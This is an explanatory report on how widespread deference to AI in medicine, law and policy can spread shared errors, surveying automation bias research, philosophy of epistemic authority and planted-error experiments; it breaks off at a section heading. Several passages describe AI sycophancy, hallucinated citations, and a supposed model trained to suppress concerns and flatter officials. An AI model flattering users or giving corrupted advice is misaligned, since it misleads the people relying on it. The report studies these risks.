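# Widespread deference to AI in medicine, law and policy: how shared errors spread and how to limit them

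## What deference to AI means and how common it is

Deference to AI means accepting a conclusion because an AI system gave it, without judging the reasons oneself. People often defer to doctors, accountants and pocket calculators, and they are usually right to. AI complicates this because thousands of people in one profession can now put the same question to the same system. Most of the systems at issue are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, runs on one.

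Suppose that over a year a thousand doctors in different hospitals each see a patient who has suddenly lost strength on one side of the body. It looks like a stroke, which is often treated in an emergency with a drug that dissolves clots. In these patients, though, the cause is a tear in the wall of the aorta, the main artery from the heart, which has cut off blood to part of the brain. Such tears usually cause severe chest pain, but these patients have none. The drug could kill them. Each doctor describes the case to the same LLM, which diagnoses a stroke and recommends the drug.

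Suppose that, without the LLM, each doctor had a one-in-ten chance of missing the tear, for individual reasons such as being tired after a night shift or never having seen the condition. About a hundred of the thousand patients would then get the wrong drug. These are random errors, and pooling a few opinions removes most of them, because a doctor who asks a colleague will probably hear the right answer. The LLM's mistake is a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case, so averaging does not remove it. If every doctor accepts the LLM's answer, all thousand patients get the wrong drug, and a doctor who asks a colleague hears the same wrong diagnosis because the colleague has consulted the same LLM.

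Doctors can be 90% accurate on average whether they err independently or all follow the same LLM, but their mistakes can be distributed very differently. Among ten kinds of difficult case with a thousand patients each, doctors who err at random one time in ten make about a thousand mistakes, roughly a hundred on each kind. If they all follow an LLM that is right on nine kinds and wrong on the tenth, they also make a thousand mistakes, but all of them affect patients with the same condition.

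A mistake that many doctors repeat from the same AI system can be easier to fix than a hundred separate mistakes by tired doctors, because the developer may be able to correct it in one place once somebody notices it. But people usually notice a mistake because someone disagrees, and few people disagree when everyone has read the same answer.

### The basic terms

*Overreliance* means following AI advice that is wrong, as when a doctor gives the drug on the LLM's advice. *Underreliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right, as when a doctor who distrusts chatbots dismisses a correct warning about the aorta. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may over-trust polished answers, and that clinicians who trust no AI answers leave useful tools unused.

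Deference differs from overreliance because a person can defer to a correct answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the term for two ways of treating an AI's output. The output can replace the user's own reasons, or the user can weigh it alongside them. Replacement, the narrower sense, is the one that matters for the spread of errors, since a doctor who still weighs her own findings may notice the AI's mistake.

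People defer because they believe the other party knows better, and that belief can be false. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts chatbots with calculators. People who rely on a calculator for sums have a fair grasp of what it does. With a chatbot, people tend to treat both the answer and the accompanying explanation as authoritative, although both are generated text. A doctor who finds the explanation convincing may feel that she has checked the answer when she has only read more of the same output.

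*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. For example, a doctor might skip measuring blood pressure in both arms, a simple check that can point to a torn aorta, because a diagnosis is already on the screen. Overreliance can also come from lack of time or not knowing about the condition.

Systematic errors often begin in the data used to train a system. AHRQ gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from old hospital records. If most of the sepsis cases in those records came from intensive care, the model may rely on the patient's ward and give too little weight to blood pressure and white cell count. It would then underestimate the risk to patients on general wards in every hospital that installed it.

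Different judges or systems can also make *correlated errors*, which means they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If two LLMs each miss one case in ten and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same case about one time in a hundred. If both miss the same case one time in fifteen, their errors are correlated.

Two further faults occur only in systems that produce language. A *hallucination* is invented content that an AI system presents as fact. In the best-known example, from 2023, a lawyer filed a brief drafted with ChatGPT that cited six nonexistent court cases. AHRQ attributes the fault to the design of LLMs, which developers optimize to predict the next likely word, not to verify facts. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a sycophantic system agrees with a doctor who types "I'm sure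 this is a stroke, do you agree?", even though a neutral question would have led it to suggest a problem with the aorta.

These two faults do not necessarily produce shared mistakes. An LLM's answers to the same question vary, so two lawyers may receive different invented cases. Sycophantic errors follow the user's opinion, so they differ from user to user unless most users start from the same misconception.

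### From cockpit alarms to chatbots

Researchers described automation bias in aviation and process control (the supervision of industrial plant from a control room) long before chatbots existed. As part of this work, *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reported two experiments on operators of a simulated plant and found that models of trust between people captured some important aspects of trust in machines.

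Aviation researchers mainly asked how a crew's attention changes once a computer also monitors the instruments. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite other instruments that contradict it.

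Skitka's first experiment shows both. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

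Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events on which the aid gave no instruction, while the unaided students missed 0.2. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On these averages, each aided student made about eleven errors, more than half of them on the twelve events that the aid got wrong. The aided students therefore made fewer errors, but their errors tended to fall on the same events, as is the case for the thousand doctors.

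The students in the experiment underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Asking people how much they trust a machine is therefore a poor way to predict how often they will follow it.

Participants who followed the computer had either checked the gauges and discounted them or never looked. Skitka ran three further studies using paper scenarios (an airplane, a car, a nuclear plant) that showed participants the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings side by side, along with how reliable each was. These participants showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the earlier participants had failed to look at the gauges, and took this as good news, because a designer can put contrary evidence in front of people more easily than change how they weigh it.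 Paper scenarios are very different from a busy cockpit, though, and Skitka called for the work to be repeated in more realistic settings.

Professional pilots made such errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerized "glass cockpit" aircraft through simulated flights with similar traps. They defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors people make when they rely on a machine's prompts instead of checking for themselves. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from an analysis after the fact, so it may reflect the kind of pilot they were. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a problem for any institution that relies on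 staff to report whether they checked.

The idea moved from aviation to medicine, where the early aids were also narrow. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultations, gives two examples. Clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken reading of a heart tracing and gave patients unnecessary drugs, and erroneous alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors. The article raises the concern that users will similarly overlook information that an LLM has made up.

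A cockpit alarm concerns one quantity, and the pilot can check it against a gauge a few inches away. A chatbot, however, answers open-ended questions, such as what is wrong with a patient, whether a precedent applies or what a policy would cost. The contrary evidence may be in a textbook, or in a line of thought that the user never began. If people go wrong mainly by failing to look, as Skitka's scenarios suggest, they should go wrong more often when a tool's mistakes are harder to find. Fluent, assured prose might add to the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The stakes of automation bias in general are clearer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, cites harms that range from false legal accusations to deaths.

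### How many people use AI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in total. No professional reference work has ever had that many readers, and OpenAI alone decides how its models behave.

Use at work is lower. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page where the polling firm Gallup tracks adoption, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their role as of August 2026, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and ranged from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries. The section on medicine separately covers physicians' use of clinical chatbots.

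*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 45% of workers use AI for their work at least once a month. As expected, this falls between Gallup's weekly and yearly figures, although the larger survey also counted self-employed and gig workers. The 9% of workers who say that AI saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. These figures don't establish whether heavy users also defer the most, but if they do, an AI's mistakes would reach the workplace mainly through a small minority of workers.

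None of these numbers measures deference. When Gallup asked AI users what they do with it at work, 51% named writing and editing, 49% search or research, and 39% general help or problem-solving. Usage figures count someone who has a chatbot tidy up an email the same as someone who asks it whether a contract clause is enforceable and acts on the reply, though the first accepts very little on the chatbot's authority and the second may accept everything.

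Time saved doesn't show whether people are deferring to AI either. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports for Gallup that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort. They may search less because AI finds good information faster, or because they have stopped looking for evidence against the first answer they get.

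Surveys of AI use can also understate deference. A judge who never uses a chatbot may still read a brief that an LLM drafted, and a patient may follow a treatment plan without knowing that their doctor consulted an LLM to develop it.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that people's relationships to AI range from using it as an instrument to near-total deference. A 2022 study it cites found that users in India often treat AI judgments as correct and safe whatever the stakes. A 2024 experiment it also cites found that people who follow AI recommendations without scrutiny make worse decisions than people who stay engaged with the reasoning. How people relate to AI varies with the task and their own expertise, so no single percentage can describe how common deference is among doctors, lawyers and voters.

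When an AI system's answer is right, people who check it and people who accept it without checking reach the same conclusion, so their behavior can be told apart only when the answer is wrong. To measure what share of AI use is deference, researchers therefore plant errors and count how many people follow them. The rates they find vary widely.

### Three conditions for harm across a population

One AI mistake can spread through a profession or an electorate only if the AI errs systematically, different systems make similar errors, and people accept them.

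If the AI's errors were random, the thousand doctors would receive a mixture of right and wrong answers and could discover the problem by comparing notes. If different systems erred on different cases, doctors who used rival products would disagree, and some of them would re-examine the patient. A profession that relies on a single system gets no such warning, even if other systems would have answered differently. If doctors caught the error, it would not affect their patients' care.

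A hypothetical example shows how the conditions combine. Suppose the thousand doctors are split equally among three LLMs. If one LLM mistakes the torn aorta for a stroke and half of its users catch the error, about 167 patients get the wrong drug. If all three LLMs make the error and half of the doctors catch it, 500 patients do. If all three make it and nine in ten doctors catch it, the number falls to 100, the same number of patients who would have been harmed if no doctor had consulted an AI.

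Much therefore depends on how often AI systems fail together and how often people notice, both of which have to be measured. The rest of the report examines whether each of the three conditions holds, first in general and then in medicine, law, government and public debate.

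## Deciding when deferring to AI is justified

The main argument for deferring to an AI starts from its track record. A doctor usually can't tell whether an AI's answer is right when she has to act on it, but she may know how often its past answers were right.

### The track-record argument

When an AI has reliably given better answers than a doctor, she will be right most often if she replaces her judgment with the AI's. Whenever she follows her own view instead, she brings back some of the mistakes the AI would have avoided. The philosopher Joseph Raz first made this argument about political authority, and fellow philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended it to beliefs.

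Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients, such as whether the patient is having a stroke. The AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their errors are independent, so when one is wrong about a patient, the other is no more likely to be wrong. Both will be right about 72 patients (90% of 80) and both wrong about two. They will disagree about the other 26, and the AI will be right about 18 of those and the doctor about eight.

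| What the doctor does when she and the AI disagree | Right answers per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 90 |
| Overrides it in a random quarter of the disagreements | 87.5 |
| Overrides it in a random half of them | 85 |
| Always follows her own view | 80 |
| Overrides it ten times, when she has information it lacked, and is right seven times | 94 |

A compromise between deferring to the AI and relying on the doctor's judgment lowers accuracy unless the doctor can tell when the AI is wrong. Overriding the AI improves accuracy only if she is right more than half the times she does so, and without extra information she is right less than a third of the time.

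Her own opinion still helps her judge how likely the AI is to be right. The AI is right 97% of the time when they agree (72 of 74 cases), but only 69% of the time when they disagree. She should accept its answer in both situations, but when they disagree she might well order a scan before giving a drug that could kill the patient.

Bjerring and Busch use this kind of reasoning to argue that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have an obligation, other things being equal, to bring their verdicts into line with the AI's. The section on medicine discusses whether AI systems have reached that point.

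However, high average accuracy can hide consistent failures on particular conditions. The LLM that missed every torn aorta was 90% accurate overall, but that average is worthless to a patient with a torn aorta. A policy that is best for each doctor can also leave a whole profession making the same mistakes, a harm calculated in a later section.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Lange uses the term *AI preemptionism* for the view that an AI's output should replace the user's own reasons. The view applies only when the AI is an artificial epistemic authority, which Lange defines as a system that is much better placed than the user to find the truth about some subject, and that the user rightly recognizes as such.

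Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be an authority, because it has no beliefs to share. According to a review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her definition is broader and covers objects and even strategies that a careful person would let stand in for herself. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI could be a source of authority without being an expert, and that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. For a doctor with a patient waiting, an AI's reliability probably matters more than whether it counts as an authority or an expert.

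Lange raises three objections to preemptionism. First, an authority can overlook something that the user knows, and an AI's general success encourages users to assume that it has already considered their reasons. Second, people who defer completely can get stuck with a bad authority. A human expert asked about something beyond her expertise may hesitate or contradict herself, but many AI systems give no such signs. Third, a doctor who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained verdict has no reasons to work from if the verdict turns out to be wrong.

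The last two objections apply more to an image classifier than to a chatbot, whose output includes reasons and sometimes expressions of uncertainty. But those reasons are also generated text, and they can be as wrong as the answer.

Lange's alternative is a *total evidence view*, in which the user weighs the AI's output, often heavily, alongside her own reasons. In practice, Lange's rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or revisit deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

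That is closer to preemptionism than the name suggests, and at least one defender of preemption accepts similar limits. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann imagines a pupil who hears that Einstein denied that any two events either are or aren't simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had such experiences too and took them into account. If she weighs them again, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from the better judgment. Grundmann adds that the expert's word doesn't displace evidence the expert may not have seen. It also has no special force when the expert relies on reasons from outside the field, or when several answers to the same evidence would be equally rational.

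So both sides let a doctor use a finding that the authority lacked, but they disagree about evidence that the authority has already considered. We can safely presume that an eminent physicist has considered a schoolchild's evidence. When a chatbot has no access to the medical record, however, the doctor knows exactly what information it has about the patient, because she typed it. Full deference presumes that the authority has already considered the doctor's evidence, and this presumption is weaker for such a chatbot than for a human specialist who has examined the patient.

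### Four grounds for withholding deference

The medical and legal cases below are hypothetical, except where they name a study.

Suppose a doctor uses an AI to read a four-year-old's chest X-ray, but its developer validated it on X-rays of adults. The product's documentation should state that this use is outside the validated domain. A lawyer faces the same problem when she asks a research tool tested on federal appeals decisions whether a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit. The answer depends on a state statute and perhaps a city ordinance, so the tool's record gives her little reason to defer to it.

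This ground for deference is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, which rarely come with a list of validated uses. A chatbot answers the question about the deposit as readily as one about federal procedure. Read strictly, Lange's rule would exclude deferring to chatbots on most of what people ask them. Lange accepts something close to this, writing that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities and that narrow, clinically validated imaging tools come closest.

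A single practitioner will have difficulty detecting systematic bias in an AI. Suppose an AI that looks for skin cancer errs on 10% of patients overall but on 20% of those with dark skin. A doctor who sees twenty dark-skinned patients a year can expect four errors instead of two. But an AI that errs on only 10% of dark-skinned patients would still make four or more errors in twenty about 13% of the time, so she couldn't conclude much even if she learned of every error. She would need records pooled from many doctors. A judge might learn from an audit that a bail algorithm counts arrests even when prosecutors later dropped the charges, and so overstates the risk from people in heavily policed neighborhoods. She would then know the direction of the bias but not its size for the defendant in front of her.

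Disagreement between comparable authorities is easier to notice. If an AI marks a tumor on a scan and a radiologist with an equally good record sees none, the treating doctor has no reason to prefer either reading and should order another test. If two legal research tools give different answers about whether the deadline for a lawsuit has passed, the lawyer should read the statute.

"Comparable" is hard to judge because few people know how a colleague and an AI would score on the same cases. In the worked example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time isn't comparable to an AI that is right 90% of the time, so this ground never applies, even though the AI is wrong in nearly a third of their disagreements. Agreement from a second AI can also mislead, because both may have the same fault.

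The last ground, evidence that the AI didn't consider, is the easiest for people to invoke for themselves. A doctor might describe a stroke to a chatbot and then find that the patient's blood pressure differs sharply between the two arms. She should not defer to the chatbot's answer, and Lange suggests that a user in her position can also ask the AI again with the new information. If she does, it would be better to leave out her own conclusion, to avoid a sycophantic reply.

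The legal equivalent is a judge who learns at a bail hearing that the defendant has a place in a drug treatment program, which the risk score ignores. From October 2016 to March 2020, bail judges in one US city saw an algorithm's recommendation for each defendant, along with information the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the current charge and the defendant's mental health. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

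*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The study compared each judge's decisions with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

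The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they reported paying attention to relevant facts that it left out, such as substance abuse and ability to pay bail. The weaker judges appeared to give more weight to demographic factors, including race. They also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case about a serious violent felony by someone on pretrial release. For most judges, the extra information made their decisions worse. The algorithm was a statistical risk score, a much narrower tool than an LLM, but judges reading an LLM's advice could misuse extra information in the same way.

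*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists made a different mistake. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Contextual information that the AI didn't have improved the radiologists' performance, as Lange's account would predict, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

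That second error matters because agreement is much weaker evidence when mistakes overlap. In the worked example, when the doctor and the AI agreed, they had a 97% chance of being right. If the AI made mistakes only on patients whom the doctor also misjudged, that chance would fall to 89%, and the AI would be right whenever the two disagreed.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. This is a serious problem for the total evidence view. Weighing the AI's answer against one's own evidence is the better policy for people who do it well, but most of the judges and the average radiologist did not. An institution that tells its staff to use their judgment should therefore record when they override the AI and check how often those overrides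 were right.

### Strange errors

Even an accurate score from the right domain shows only how often a system errs, not what kinds of errors it makes. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Judged by accuracy alone, the AI's answer is better supported, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that accuracy isn't enough.

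People have a fair idea of what an oncologist's 50 mistakes look like because they make similar mistakes themselves, but they lack that background knowledge about the AI's ten. In one demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Classifiers can fail in similar ways on unaltered photographs.

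Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error *strange* if it results from a detail of the input that people can't notice or would consider irrelevant, and if the error would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth. Their medical example is an AI that chooses among hundreds of neurological conditions and, because of some obscure pattern in the data, diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumor.

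An AI's strange errors can be hard to notice. Anyone can see the mistake when an AI labels a panda a gibbon, but "meningitis" is an ordinary diagnosis in a neurology report, and a doctor who doesn't yet know that the patient has a tumor has no reason to question it. Checks designed for human mistakes may also fail to catch an AI's errors, because a senior doctor knows what tired trainees tend to miss but doesn't know what an AI tends to miss.

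The AI can make fewer mistakes than the oncologist and still do more harm. If its average mistake were more than five times as harmful as the oncologist's, its ten mistakes would do more damage than the oncologist's 50, but the accuracy scores would be the same because they count all mistakes equally.

The risk of strange errors depends on how many answers a question allows. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a yes-or-no answer can be radically wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. A chatbot's possible answers are practically unlimited, which leaves more room for bizarre ones. Rathkopf and Heinrichs draw mainly on image classifiers, though, so their evidence doesn't show how often current LLMs make strange errors.

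One remedy would be to approve only systems whose answers are never further from the truth than a set limit, as judged by experts. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite set of tests can prove a system will never exceed that limit, and that the rule might exclude an accurate system with a few bizarre errors in favor of one that makes many ordinary errors.

Strange errors also weaken Lange's first ground. To the doctor, the tumor scan looks like thousands that the AI has read correctly. If an imperceptible detail puts it outside the domain in which the AI has been validated, she can't know that.

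Philosophers disagree about what people should do when they notice that an answer is absurd. The standard example is a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Grundmann argues that absurdity alone is no reason to reject an expert's judgment, because true claims often sound absurd to laypeople. For example, few people believe at first that adding 12 meters to a rope fitted tightly around the equator would let it stand about 1.9 meters off the ground all the way around. Grundmann thinks a patient may reject the expert's judgment only for reasons from outside the expert's field, such as the physical impossibility of swallowing that many pills.

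The argument for deferring to an expert depends on the expert having weighed the evidence more skillfully than the person deferring could. An AI's high score doesn't establish that it has done so in the case at hand, so a bizarre answer from an AI is a better reason to stop and check than the same answer from a human specialist.

### Questions with no answer key

A biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right, and a court ruling can show whether a lawyer predicted it correctly. No test shows how much a government should sacrifice today for people who will live in 200 years. The outcomes of long-range strategies may take decades to arrive, and nobody can rerun history to see how the rejected policy would have done. Without checked answers, an AI has no track record on these questions to justify deferring to it. Success in mathematics or programming is weak evidence that it would answer them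 well, because developers can train a system on vast numbers of checked answers in those fields.

People who can't check an answer often look at who gave it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), argues that a text written by a human expert provides better evidence that its view is worth thinking about than an LLM's output does. Schwitzgebel therefore wants philosophy journals to reject AI-written submissions. The argument concerns which views deserve a reader's time, and an LLM's view could still be correct.

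*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous blogger for the research group Forethought, is much more optimistic. It proposes that people eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. The essay argues that developers could make such AIs more virtuous than people, and that the AIs would also be more intelligent and able to decide quickly enough when technology is changing very fast. It also argues that past societies committed grave wrongs they failed to recognize, and that ours is probably no exception. It points out that voters already hand power to representatives, and each generation to the next.

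Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. They should also be skilled at philosophy, be far more intelligent than people, and have coherent values that remain open to revision. They should have made good decisions at lower stakes, such as in running a company, and then advised on high-stakes decisions for a period before making them alone. Bentham's Bulldog isn't arguing for obeying today's chatbots, which he says lack stable preferences.

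Running a company well would show that an AI can reach measurable goals, but not that it is right about which goals matter. Bentham's Bulldog recognizes this difficulty in *Can AI do philosophy?* and describes two ways around it. In one, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This could work if people and AIs can recognize better philosophy than they can produce, as readers often can. But equally skilled philosophers reach opposite conclusions, so the grading might reward ever more sophisticated defenses of incompatible views.

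The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. Researchers would see which AI did best on questions that can be checked, such as forecasts, and then ask that AI the questions that can't. The plan fails if ethics depends on starting intuitions that forecasting never tests. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and suggests trusting conclusions that different methods converge on. Convergence would be much less reassuring if the AIs had all learned from the same texts.

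The opposing worry is that an AI capable of giving good advice could still give corrupted advice. Developers have a commercial interest in some of the answers, above all on whether AI development should slow down. A company could train its model to stop raising concerns about the pace of development, and users would see only a calm, reasonable reply. Sycophancy adds to the problem. A good doctor puts the patient's health ahead of what the patient wants to hear, but a model trained to please may tell an official that her plan is wise whether or not it is. Flattery about a moral question may never be exposed the way a test result eventually exposes flattery about a diagnosis.

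Bentham's Bulldog sets sensible conditions for deferring to AI, but nobody yet has a reliable way to verify the most important ones, and commercial pressure would make it more likely that a system is wrongly judged to meet them. The case for deferring on these questions is therefore weak for now. AI still has plenty of uses here, because an ethical argument, unlike a pattern in an X-ray, can be set out in full for the reader to judge.

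Many policy questions mix factual questions with value judgments. An official deciding whether to build a flood wall might reasonably defer to an AI's forecast of water levels if its past forecasts have been more accurate than those of the city's engineers. But a good record on water levels gives the official no reason to accept the AI's answer about how much today's taxpayers should pay to protect people who haven't been born yet.

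## Measuring how often people catch an AI's mistakes

An AI's track record shows how often it errs, but not how many of those errors its users will catch. Experiments with planted errors can measure that.

### How researchers measure reliance

Suppose a law firm wants to know how often its associates catch an AI's mistakes about whether filing deadlines have passed. It picks 100 yes-or-no questions with known answers and arranges for the AI to get 80 right and 20 wrong. The share of the 20 wrong answers that associates accept measures their overreliance, and the share of the 80 right answers that they reject measures their underreliance. A second group of associates answers without the AI, to show how many questions associates get right on their own. The firm should also ask both groups how confident they are, since an associate who is confidently wrong is unlikely to ask a colleague.

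Overall accuracy can't replace these measurements. An associate who accepts everything the AI says gets 80 questions right. If unaided associates get 70 right, the AI looks like a success, even though nobody has caught any of its mistakes. Agreement with the AI is no better, because associates who check a right answer also agree with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this subject and left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or how often people switched to the AI's answer.

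In 20 of the 22, people answered in steps, typically giving their own answer first, then seeing the AI's advice and getting a chance to revise their answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for such data. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. *Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which the person switches when her first answer was wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

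Suppose an associate starts out wrong on 15 questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on 12 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 80%. On ten other questions, she starts out right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer on four of those, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. Overall she switches on 18 of the 25 questions, a switch fraction of 72%, but you can't tell from that figure alone that six of the switches were mistakes.

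People at work often consult a chatbot before forming an opinion, so an experiment that makes them answer first may understate how much they defer to the chatbot.

### Shaw and Nave's experiments

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let participants choose whether and when to consult an AI. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran three experiments, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. Participants tried seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

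Participants with AI access had a ChatGPT window next to each puzzle, running GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, always with a short explanation. The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, and a third of them had no AI.

| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
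|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

With equal weight on the two AI rows, people with the AI averaged about 51%, higher than the unaided group, even though the AI was wrong half the time. That average doesn't show the 14-point drop on the puzzles where the AI failed.

Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time, overruled it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call following the wrong answer *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

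The 73% figure excludes puzzles on which people never opened the chat, and it doesn't measure how hard anyone thought. Some people who gave the AI's wrong answer would have given it without any AI, because it was also the answer that comes to mind first. Unaided participants got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop is therefore a better estimate of the harm that wrong advice did, though the 73% figure is better for estimating how many of an AI's errors someone who consults it will fail to catch.

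Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who happened to get more wrong advice.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%), but in the pooled data the limit reduced successful corrections to about 6%. Under the time limit, people who used the AI at least twice got 71% of puzzles right when it was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 33% without AI.

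In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They overruled 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the comparison group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more suspicious. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles the AI got wrong, compared with 64% when they had no AI.

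People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about four times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. Those odds were roughly half as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of hard thinking, and nearly two-thirds lower for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test.

### Feedback, money and saying "I don't know"

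Shaw and Nave offered money and feedback together, so their results can't show which one helped. Two later sets of experiments separate them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people the correct answers changes how often they follow an advisor. Participants discussed five questions, mostly on science and logic, with an advisor, in most cases an LLM that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or never right. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to follow the reliable advisor 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable advisor no more often than the unreliable one (38% and 48%).

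Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time on a question they felt unsure about. This was a harsher test than ordinary use, because the assistant was trying to persuade people of false answers, whereas most chatbot errors are accidental. But professionals often work without quick feedback, for example when officials have to wait years to see a policy's results.

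Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested financial incentives without giving participants feedback. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about minor visual details in films, which the AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and people with it answered 10% correctly, but average confidence was about 30 without AI and 76 with it. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they asked the AI a little less often, and accuracy among those with AI rose to 17%.

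Participants could also answer "I don't know", which Shaw and Nave didn't measure. In an experiment that didn't pay for accuracy, people without AI chose this answer for 44% of questions, and people who could consult the AI chose it for 3%. Paying for accuracy raised the share among people with AI to 8% at most. This matters at work because a doctor who sees a plausible answer on her screen may not call a specialist, which she would probably do if she realized that she didn't know.

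### How many errors survive review

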